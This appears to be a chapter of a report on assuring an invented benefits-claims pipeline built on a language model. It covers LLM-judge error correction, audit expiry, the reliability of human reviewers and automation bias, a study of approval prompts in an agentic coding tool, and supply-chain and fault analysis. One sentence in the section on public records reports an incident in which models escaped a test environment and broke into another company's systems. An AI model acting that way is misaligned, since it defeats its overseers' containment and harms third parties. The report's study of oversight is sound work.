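LLM judges vary widely in accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%. A judge can also share the faults of the model it grades. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's existing scoring model to select training examples, the results were even worse than with a general-purpose judge. They suspect that the scoring model, like Claude at the time, was a poor guide to proper behaviour in the dilemmas involved.

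Judges can do better when each question has a short, definite answer. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade every response. A model from another company later reviewed the answers marked wrong and rated only about 3% of them as possibly right. It did not review the answers marked correct.

Two rates describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, and specificity is the share of right decisions that it leaves alone. If *p* is the true share of wrong decisions, the share it flags, *q*, combines real errors and false alarms:

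q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges in the same way.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of the agency's decisions and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected error rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. That is 260 errors in 10,000 decisions, which is close to the pipeline's actual 280. The uncorrected figure would be 500.

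*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected error rate can be too high or too low. With this judge, it is too high whenever the true error rate is below 13% and too low whenever the true rate is above 13%, so it can make a good pipeline look worse than it is and a bad one look better.

The correction estimates how many decisions are wrong, but not which ones. Of the 500 flagged decisions, about 208 are real errors and 292 are false alarms, and the judge misses another 52 errors. The flagged decisions are still worth rereading, since about 42% of them are wrong, compared with under 3% of a random sample.

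### When the correction breaks down

The agency has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from decisions that people have also checked. When errors are rare, small mistakes in those estimates can greatly change the corrected error rate. If the specificity in the example were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate would fall from 2.6% to 1.3%. At 0.95 it would be zero, and at 0.94 it would be negative, which is impossible.

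Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting margin of error. If caseworkers had checked 100 right and 100 wrong decisions, the 2.6% estimate would have a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, making it nearly useless. With 1,000 right and 100 wrong decisions, the margin would shrink to about 1.5 points. Most of the extra checking should go into right decisions, because they are so numerous that even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than there are real errors.

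If caseworkers checked 1,100 decisions at random and ignored the judge, their estimate would have a margin of error of about 1 point. For this judge and this error rate, the correction is a poor use of caseworkers' time. PPI++, which Fiedler also tests, makes better use of the same work. It starts from the error rate caseworkers found in their sample and uses the judge only to adjust for differences between the sample and the full set of decisions.

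The correction also becomes unstable when a judge is weak. Its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that flags right and wrong decisions equally often has a J of 0. As J approaches 0, dividing by it magnifies any error in the other figures.

Reusing a judge's measured error rates for another model is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new decisions contain a different mix of right and wrong answers, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler found that they can also depend on which model wrote it. On mathematics questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a similar J for answers by two small models, 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, its J was only 0.18 for Gemma 3 but 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, a judge from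 another company, showed a similar gap in biology, so a judge's bias about its own family of models probably didn't cause the gap. Using shared error rates to compare the two models could even lead to a confident conclusion that the less accurate one is better.

This could easily happen to the claims agency. Suppose it measures the judge's accuracy on its current pipeline and then tests a new one that writes more persuasive explanations. The new pipeline is wrong 4% of the time, but the judge catches only 50% of its errors, down from 80%. The judge would flag about 4.9% of decisions, and correcting that rate with the old accuracy figures would give an estimated error rate of 2.4%. Because the estimate for the current pipeline is 2.6%, the agency would switch to the new one, even though it is wrong 4% of the time. To avoid this, caseworkers need to check some of the new pipeline's decisions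 before anyone compares the two.

The formula also relies on human answers being correct. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews evidence that human graders are unreliable too. It describes a study by Messer and colleagues in which 28 graders marked computing work using the same rubric but hardly agreed with one another, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. Caseworkers applying an income limit would probably agree more often than these graders did, but a second opinion on some of their decisions is as useful as a second opinion on labels.

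### How audits expire

Even a sound test describes the pipeline only on the day of the test. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result remains valid for up to a year. Facchini's investment study examined whether such a result would still describe a model that the provider controls. It ran the same test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

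By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four models used in the first, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, had the same name and received the same prompts, but its overall pattern of bias had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth, and an apparent preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared.

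The evidence for a change comes from testing all nine measured effects together. No single effect changed significantly under the strictest test, which allowed for differences between individual names. The 2025 responses contain no record of which model produced them, so Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it ran the model. Most of the effects changed more over the year than in the five weeks between the last two rounds, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation.

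The general finding was more stable than the numbers. Every model in every round favoured elite founders on the main investment pitch, and the preference held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last round. An auditor could therefore have predicted in 2025 that a replacement model would share this bias, but not how large it would be or whether it would affect the amount invested or the decision to invest.

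Providers do not promise a year's notice. Facchini found stated notice periods ranging from none to six months, usually in documentation that the provider can edit. In the two cases where the stated period could be compared with the actual one, OpenAI and Mistral had promised six months and gave three. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced the change in a changelog, but the model's responses contained no notice of it.

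A fixed model version, which the agency would request in its contract, prevents some changes in a model's behaviour but not all. According to OpenAI's documentation, infrastructure changes a few times a year can alter a model's output. Anthropic's promise of stable versions does not cover safety filters or default settings. In Facchini's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders more strongly in October than five weeks earlier, although its responses carried the same version name. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so the difference may be ordinary variation, but an agency that logged only version names would have had no reason to check for a change.

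Every score the agency relies on needs a date and, like each claim, a record of the prompt and model version. The agency should repeat the full evaluation whenever the provider announces a change or the weekly test claims produce unusual results. If preparing new test claims and evaluating a replacement takes four months, three months' notice is too short, so the agency would have to start before the provider gives notice.

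## How far a remaining human reviewer can be relied on

The claims agency still has a caseworker read every refusal before the letter goes out. The caseworker is also a trust dependency and, like a model judge, has two error rates: the share of wrong refusals they miss and the share of correct refusals they overturn.

Suppose the caseworker catches 60% of the 180 wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 5% of the 900 correct ones. The caseworker then corrects 108 errors and adds 45, so the monthly number of errors falls from 280 to 217. Because there are five correct refusals for every wrong one, a small rate of mistaken reversals can cancel out a much larger catch rate. A caseworker who caught 15% of the wrong refusals and overturned 3% of the correct ones would fix 27 errors and add 27, leaving the total at 280.

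### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product would probably make fewer and different mistakes, so these rates don't apply directly to clinics, but they show that experience gives only partial protection.

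Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to choose three of five job applicants for interview. People who saw no AI recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The résumés were deliberately similar in quality, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI, and the effect may be weaker when one applicant is clearly better. In an experiment by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed an AI's advice just as often whether or not its developers had designed it to be fair.

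Disagreeing with the software is often more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when each correction took extra effort. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit eligibility. A staff member at a civil society organisation raised the hypothetical concern that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify each disagreement in a report for quality-assurance staff to check. If the invented agency's caseworkers needed 15 minutes to confirm a refusal and 35 to reverse one, anyone with a daily target would fall behind by more than one file for each error they corrected.

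Some errors are invisible to the reviewer. If the model counts a £200 birthday present as income and the caseworker sees only the finished record, the refusal looks correct. The original bank statement might reveal the mistake, but reading it takes longer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also finds that explanations do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

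Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. A caseworker who reads 30 of the pipeline's refusals a day will see about five wrong ones. If a better model reduced the monthly number of wrong refusals from 180 to 18, the same caseworker would see one about every two days, and agreeing out of habit would nearly always be correct. Improving the model could therefore make the review less effective.

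### The approval-prompt study

Claude Code used to ask its users, by default, to approve actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the tool proposed. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading the requests.

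In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely explanation, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

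Using both safeguards would have added little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, so the two would have caught 943 between them, or 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an automated check should therefore measure how many of the remaining errors the reviewer catches, because the reviewer's overall catch rate may overstate this.

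Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands each side wrongly refused. A caseworker with 15 minutes for each file has a different job from a programmer who is interrupted dozens of times a day, so the agency should not assume that its caseworkers catch 13.6% of errors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

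The agency could use the same method to measure its own review. If it slipped 20 refusals with known errors into the caseworkers' files each month, it would have 120 results after six months. A catch rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

### Where people improved the result

Trials in public administration and medicine have had better results. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a US child protection agency where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. In a randomised trial covering 4,681 children, the teams could consult an algorithm's risk score for some of the families. Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The algorithm used only past records, while the workers also knew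 about the current allegation. Nearly all the benefit came from complex cases.

This comparison shows that the algorithm helped the workers, but not whether the workers improved on the algorithm, because the law ruled out decisions based on the score alone. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the results of using the algorithm alone, under assumptions that favoured it. Children did slightly better when workers made the decisions with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than when workers decided without the score, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

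In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had general cardiologists assess 107 patients with and without a language model. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used the model found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the others. The trial did not test the model alone, but one case shows how a reviewer can catch a mistake. The model, which did not have the test dates, flagged two measurements of a patient's heart function as contradictory. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests.

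In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), students who used ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the model alone and 32.4% for students without it. The students' lead over the model was six answers out of 102, so it could easily be chance. Recording their own diagnosis before seeing the model's did not fully protect the students from its mistakes. In the one case that the model usually got wrong, 73.5% of them were right before seeing its diagnosis and 52.9% afterwards.

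One difference from the less encouraging experiments is the participants' expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. But expertise cannot be the whole explanation, since the radiologists were experts too. The social workers and cardiologists also had facts that the software lacked and the freedom to act on them. None of these trials tested that advantage separately, but the results suggest that a caseworker who can telephone a claimant or an employer will catch more errors than one who only rereads the model's record.

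People do not always improve a decision when they disagree with an AI. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a hiring experiment in which an AI assessment picked up potential that recruiters overlooked, and the recruiters showed several cognitive biases.

### Which cases to review

Having a person decide every case can reduce accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants whether statements were true and showed them an AI's calibrated estimate of the probability. When the estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, clearly better than the 50% they would have achieved by following the AI. When it was 81%, they were right about 78% of the time and would have done better to follow the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than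 when the estimate was 50%.

Participants who decided every statement with the AI's help were right 72.3% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone (73.3%). Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues projected the results for the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated 86.4% accuracy for the AI alone, 83.0% with people deciding every case and 86.7% with people deciding only the 13.9% of cases where the AI was uncertain. The projection assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to the old one's, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers. Still, it suggests that as models improve, people may add less accuracy even on the uncertain cases.

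Sending only uncertain cases to people misses the cases where the model is confident and wrong. If a claimant never mentioned a lodger, for example, the model can be confident in an incorrect income figure. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) looks at how to automate as many answers as possible while limiting the error rate among those released without review, and derives a minimum amount of expert checking needed to do this safely. An agency therefore has to pay for checks on some of the confident claims as well as the uncertain ones.

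Another design hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used more than 41,000 past decisions to simulate a process in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This process was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

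The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When a person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who received the AI's answer as advice. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The process was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. For an agency that employs reviewers mainly to stop wrongful refusals, rejecting fewer of the AI's wrong answers could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

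The table compares the options for the invented pipeline, on the assumption that the 1,000 least certain claims contain 60% of the errors and that 60 people appeal each month, half of whom were wrongly refused.

| What caseworkers review | Files per month | Wrong refusals included | Wrong approvals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 10,000 | 180 | 100 |
| Every refusal | 1,080 | 180 | 0 |
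| The least certain claims | 1,000 | 108 | 60 |
| A random sample | 500 | 9 | 5 |
| Appeals | 60 | 30 | 0 |

These are the errors a reviewer could find, and any the reviewer misses will go uncorrected. Reviewing uncertain claims instead of refusals would take about the same time and let the reviewer catch up to 60 wrong approvals, but 72 wrongly refused people would lose the chance of a correction before the letter goes out. An agency that considers wrongful refusals more serious than wrongful approvals should probably keep reviewing every refusal.

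Reviewing a random sample corrects very few decisions, but it is the easiest way to estimate how many errors of each kind the pipeline makes, including errors in decisions it rated as high-confidence. Appeals miss errors affecting people who give up, and hardly anyone appeals a decision that gives them money they should not have received. But claimants who appeal can supply facts that are not in any file, such as the reason for a one-off payment.

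Appeals work better when people can see the evidence against them. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) records that claimants in Idaho obtained full access to the evidence about a Medicaid system and won, while a challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed without any access. Access is not always necessary, since California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment system without granting it.

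### The dispute over nominal oversight

Many laws rely on human review to make automated decisions acceptable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human review the safeguard that every regime relies on, and describes an experiment by Green and Chen that casts doubt on it. Participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

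Green (2022), quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić's *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), argues that people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them, and that these policies therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms. On this view, a reviewer who catches few errors can be worse than none, because having one helps an agency defend a system it should have rejected and gives it someone to blame. Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main source of oversight.

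Kandikatla and Radeljić reply that the amount of oversight should depend on the risk. People would take an active part in high-risk and medium-risk decisions and only monitor low-risk ones, and reviewers would need proper training and the authority to challenge the system. They illustrate this framework with examples but do not test whether it reduces errors. The child protection trial is better evidence against Green's general claim, because the workers used an algorithm without simply following it, and children were safer. But they worked in teams, had their own information and kept full control of the decision, so the trial does not show that a lone caseworker who approves a finished record can be relied on.

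The two sides could agree on a test. Dedyaev judges whether oversight is real by how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the system is accurate, so an agency also needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate. In the invented pipeline, a perfect caseworker would overturn one refusal in six. A caseworker who overturned only 3% of refusals, or about 32 a month, would miss at least 148 of the 180 wrong ones. If the agency has measured neither how often its caseworkers catch errors nor how often they reverse correct decisions, Green's objection applies in full, and the agency has no basis for assuming that the review leaves fewer than 280 errors a month.

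## Finding the dependencies

An agency can find out in two stages what its decisions rely on. First, staff draw a dependency map, a graph that shows what each part of the pipeline relies on and who controls that part. The map shows which parts can affect a decision but not how often they do, so staff then change one part at a time and count the decisions that change.

### Drawing the map

Staff start from the decision and work backwards. A payment in the claims pipeline depends directly on the policy engine's rules and on the record the language model filled in. For each of these, staff ask what must be true for it to work, who controls it and what evidence they have that it works. They then ask the same questions about whatever each one relies on.

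People tracing a pipeline's dependencies stop when they reach a part with evidence good enough to rely on, or when they lose access, for example because the provider will not disclose who labelled its training data. An undisclosed part should stay on the map, marked as unknown, because leaving it out would make the pipeline seem to rely on fewer things than it does.

| Part | What must be true | Who controls it | Evidence | Relies on |
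|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | The rules match the law | Agency engineers | Caseworkers' test claims | Written rules, claim record |
| Claim record | Income, savings and household are correct | Agency and provider | Comparison of a sample with the original documents | Claimant's documents, system prompt, language model |
| System prompt | It defines income as the law does | Policy staff | Two named approvals for each change | Income guidance |
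| Test claims | Their labelled answers are right | Evaluation staff | A second opinion on a sample | Income guidance, claimants' documents |
| Income guidance | It covers every kind of income in the law | One policy officer | None | Benefit law |
| Claimant's documents | They are genuine and complete | Claimants, employers, banks | Payroll data for some claims | Unknown |
| Language model | It still behaves as it did in tests | Provider | Weekly test claims | Training data, provider's instructions |
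| Training data | Its labels are right | Provider and its suppliers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Refusal review | The caseworker catches wrong refusals | Agency managers | Refusals with planted errors | Claim record, original documents |

The income guidance is an internal note that one officer wrote years ago, and it does not appear on any diagram of the software. Suppose it omits rent from lodgers, and that this causes 60 of the pipeline's 100 wrong approvals. Policy staff wrote the system prompt from the guidance, so the model leaves the rent out. Evaluation staff labelled the test claims from the same guidance, so the test counts those approvals as correct. With a representative set of test claims, the agency would measure 220 errors in 10,000 instead of 280, and could not tell from the score that the guidance was at fault. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several parts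 or safeguards fail at once.

Staff can search the map for other faults of this kind. For each safeguard, they list everything upstream of it and everything upstream of the part it checks, then look for items that appear on both lists. Besides the income guidance, the claim record and the test claims also share the claimants' documents, so a forged payslip could produce a wrong record and a matching wrong label.

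*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) provides a checklist for people without much AI expertise. It divides the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and users identify who fills each role within them. For data, the roles are creating it, hosting it, collecting it into a dataset and using it. Separating these roles can reveal risks that a single question about "the data supplier" would miss. For example, the compiler of a very large dataset may keep only links to web pages that other people host. An attacker who buys an expired web address used in those links can change what the next developer downloads from it. Sheh and Geappen leave it to future work to test whether the checklist helps organisations adopt better controls.

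Design documents often leave out what happens when something is unavailable. In one of Sheh and Geappen's examples, a hospital's chatbot normally uses a specialised medical model but silently switches to a general one when the medical model is down. A hospital that knows about the substitute can insist that the chatbot display a warning. An update can also add a dependency, such as an AI-enhanced keyboard that predicts text on a tablet used for patient records. The claims agency should therefore trace some real claims through the logs and list every outside service that its software contacted in the past month. It should also ask caseworkers what they do when they know the system's answer is wrong, a question that would have uncovered the fictitious data in Colorado.

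### Inventories and bills of materials

Banks have kept lists of their models for years. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US regulators issued on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes an effective inventory as having enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. The combined risk depends on how the models interact and whether they share data, assumptions or methods. The agency found this kind of overlap in its income guidance.

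However, the guidance would cover little of the claims pipeline. It excludes generative AI, including language models, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank that ran such a pipeline could follow the guidance and list neither the language model nor the policy engine. The regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out, but the guidance is not enforceable. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), adds that the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and that the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of generative AI.

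In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that applies mainly to generative systems and AI agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure instead of its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's inventory may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin, monitoring and continuity arrangements. The risk assessment includes dependence on other systems. This framework creates no requirements for banks either. A benefits agency could borrow from both documents, but it should list everything that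 can change a decision, whether or not anyone calls it a model.

An inventory lists systems, while a software bill of materials lists the components inside one. When a component is found to be faulty, an organisation can use these lists to identify which of its products contain it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published minimum contents for an AI version, which add to the ordinary software list. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* describes seven groups of information: the list itself, the system's properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls and performance. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary but may help organisations meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

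Sheh and Geappen compare a bill of materials to the ingredients list on food, and a model card, which describes a model's performance and intended uses, to the nutrition label. Food manufacturers also record the batch numbers of their ingredients so that they can recall only the products affected by a contaminated delivery. The agency would need similar detail, because a description such as "trained on public and licensed data" would not help it decide whether a newly discovered labelling error affected its model.

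Existing lists often lack that detail. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined bills of materials generated from public model repositories on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The lists consistently had the required structure but contained only limited information specific to AI. A buyer who checks only the format of a supplier's file therefore learns little about its contents. Even a complete file would not include the agency's income guidance, because the supplier has never seen it.

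### Tracing suppliers through public records

A provider has suppliers of its own, and the agency has no contract with them. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, traced such links from public documents. Starting with 36 model providers, they ran Google searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from the documents, such as investments, partnerships and the supply of models or data. The dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers removed those that appeared fewer than three times.

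Some entries show how an organisation can depend on a company it has never dealt with. IBM, for example, rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need larger ones. Scale AI, which prepares training data, has worked for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. An agency that uses one company's model to check another's may wrongly assume the two are independent if the same supplier prepared training data for both. The dataset doesn't show whether a particular pair of models shares a supplier, because it links organisations rather than versions of their products.

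The network is also concentrated. Among companies with established links, the most connected 10% account for about 80% of the relationships, which suggests that faults at a few companies could affect many others. This figure does not measure market share, because Cen and colleagues counted relationships rather than sales and began with large model providers.

The entries appear fairly accurate. Cen and colleagues checked 50 at random and confirmed every detail they looked at in 45. They could not check the sources for four. The remaining entry described a real relationship but listed it as proposed when it was already established. This check could not measure how many relationships were missing.

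Public records leave out confidential contracts, and the searches left further gaps because they were in English and missed pages behind paywalls. Press releases can exaggerate a relationship or omit parts of it. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document in a given month, so the searches may have missed many others. In contrast, 35 documents cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Documents can disagree even about a widely covered relationship. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI appears in 31 documents from February 2026, but some put it at up to $100 billion and others at roughly $20 billion.

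A small firm that packages language models for benefits offices might not appear in the dataset. The dataset also describes each relationship as of the date of its source document, so a listed supplier may since have lost the contract. The agency can use the dataset to decide what to ask its provider, but it should not treat a missing link as evidence that two companies are independent.

### Fault trees and STPA

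The map shows what is connected, and a fault tree shows which combinations of failures would produce a particular bad result. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts with one unwanted event and works back through its causes, joining them with OR gates where any one cause is enough and AND gates where all of them must occur.

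```
An eligible claimant receives a refusal letter
AND
 ├─ The pipeline wrongly refuses the claim
 │   OR
 │    ├─ The record overstates income
 │    ├─ The record omits a required fact
 │    └─ A rule is stricter than the law
 └─ The caseworker does not correct the refusal
     OR
      ├─ The caseworker sees only the faulty record
      └─ The caseworker has the evidence but misses the error
```

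The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event. Each set in this tree seems to need two failures, such as a record that overstates income and a caseworker who misses the error. But if caseworkers see only the finished record, a birthday present counted as income is enough to cause the event by itself. Nobody reviews approvals, so a tree for wrong approvals would have no AND gate at the top, and any single cause in it would be enough. The analyst can also attach probabilities to the causes, which the next section covers.

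Fault trees are most useful when harm results from something breaking. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to cases like the robodebt scheme, where the software did what its designers had specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA based on the view that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts.

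An STPA team first agrees which losses it wants to prevent. It then draws the control structure, which shows the controllers that give instructions to each part of the system and the information they get back. A controller can be a manager, a caseworker or a piece of software. For each instruction, the team looks for unsafe control actions, which can take four forms.

| Form | Example in the claims pipeline |
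|---|---|
| No action when one is needed | The engine does not approve payment to an eligible claimant |
| An action that causes harm | The engine approves payment to an ineligible claimant |
| An action at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The refusal letter goes out before the caseworker's review |
| An action that stops too soon or lasts too long | Payments continue for months after the claimant's income has risen above the limit |

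Finally, the team asks what could lead the controller to act that way. In robodebt, the unsafe action was raising a debt against someone who owed nothing. The system's only feedback was the recipient's reply to a letter, and it raised a debt when no reply came. A team that asked why else someone would fail to reply might have thought of people who had moved house or no longer had payslips from years before, without needing to find a bug.

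The same questions apply to managers. Keeping a faulty pipeline in service is an unsafe control action, and managers are likely to take it if successful appeals are their only information about wrong refusals. STPA is therefore good for finding dependencies outside the software. But it takes a lot of time from people who know the work, and they have no rule for deciding when their list is complete. A benefits agency could reasonably do one STPA study of the whole service and draw fault trees for the two or three results it most wants to avoid.

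### Changing one part at a time

A finished map may list dozens of parts, too many for the agency to examine with equal care. To measure how much a part matters, staff can change it, hold everything else fixed, and count the decisions that change. The easiest way to do this is to replay logged claims. For each claim, the log must include the original documents, the prompt, the model's version and settings, the record, the rules in force and the result. It must also include any responses other systems returned at the time, because a source such as an employer's payroll file may have changed since.

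Staff should first run the unchanged pipeline twice to see how much its answers vary. Suppose 12 of 2,000 claims get a different decision the second time. If 52 decisions change after an edit to the prompt, that is about 40 more than ordinary variation would explain. The excess is 2% of claims, or about 200 a month.

Caseworkers then need to read the changed claims, because an edit can correct some decisions and make others wrong. At 15 minutes per claim, reading 52 would take 13 hours, while rereading all 2,000 would take 500 hours.

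Staff can find out which lines of a prompt matter by removing them one at a time, as Anthropic's engineers did in April 2026 when they traced a fault in Claude Code. If removing a line changes nothing, the line may be unnecessary, or it may concern a situation that does not occur in the sample.

Changes to rules are easier to test because the policy engine can run without the language model, so the agency can rerun all 10,000 stored records in one go. It could treat four-weekly pay as monthly pay in one run and convert it properly in another, and any difference in the results would come from that choice. Cedar's comparison tool can determine whether two sets of rules ever produce different decisions, but only a replay shows how many claimants the difference affects.

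A model swap gives another model the same documents and prompt to measure how far decisions depend on the choice of model. Staff have usually adjusted the prompt to suit the current model, so a replacement may do badly at first because the prompt needs a few edits. The swap is still a useful rehearsal, because the provider may retire the current model at a few months' notice. Staff should compare the records as well as the decisions, since two models can record different incomes and still reach the same decision.

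Caseworkers' reviews are harder to replay, because a caseworker may remember the file and a second reading takes as much work as the first. To learn whether seeing the bank statements improves caseworkers' reviews, the agency can randomly assign new refusals to be reviewed with or without the statements.

Small samples can miss rare dependencies. If a part changes one decision in 1,000, it affects ten people a month, but a replay of 500 claims has about a 61% chance of including none of the affected decisions. Staff would need to replay about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can improve their chances by adding unusual claims, such as those from irregular earners or people with lodgers, and can report those results separately.

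### Tracing decisions to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's outputs would change if particular examples were removed from its training data. The direct method is to retrain the model without an example and compare the outputs. A deployer cannot do this with a provider's model, and testing 10,000 examples individually would take 10,000 training runs.

Influence functions offer a shortcut. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang adapted them from older statistical work. The estimated effect of removing one training example is:

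change in error ≈ (1/*n*) × *a*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*b*

Here, *n* is the number of training examples. The list *b* describes how a small change in each of the model's internal values would affect its error on the removed example, and *a* describes the same for the decision under investigation. The matrix *H* describes how the error over the whole training set curves as those values change. If the result is positive, removing the example would increase the error on this decision, so the example was helping. If it is large and negative, the example may have done harm.

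For a model with billions of internal values, *H* is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. They check the resulting estimates by training models on many subsets of the data and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. Ilyas and Engstrom, who introduced a method called MAGIC in 2025, wrote that existing estimates for large neural networks often correlated only weakly with the true effects. MAGIC came close to the true effects in tests on fairly small models, but it has to work back through the training process for each output it explains, which requires full access to that process.

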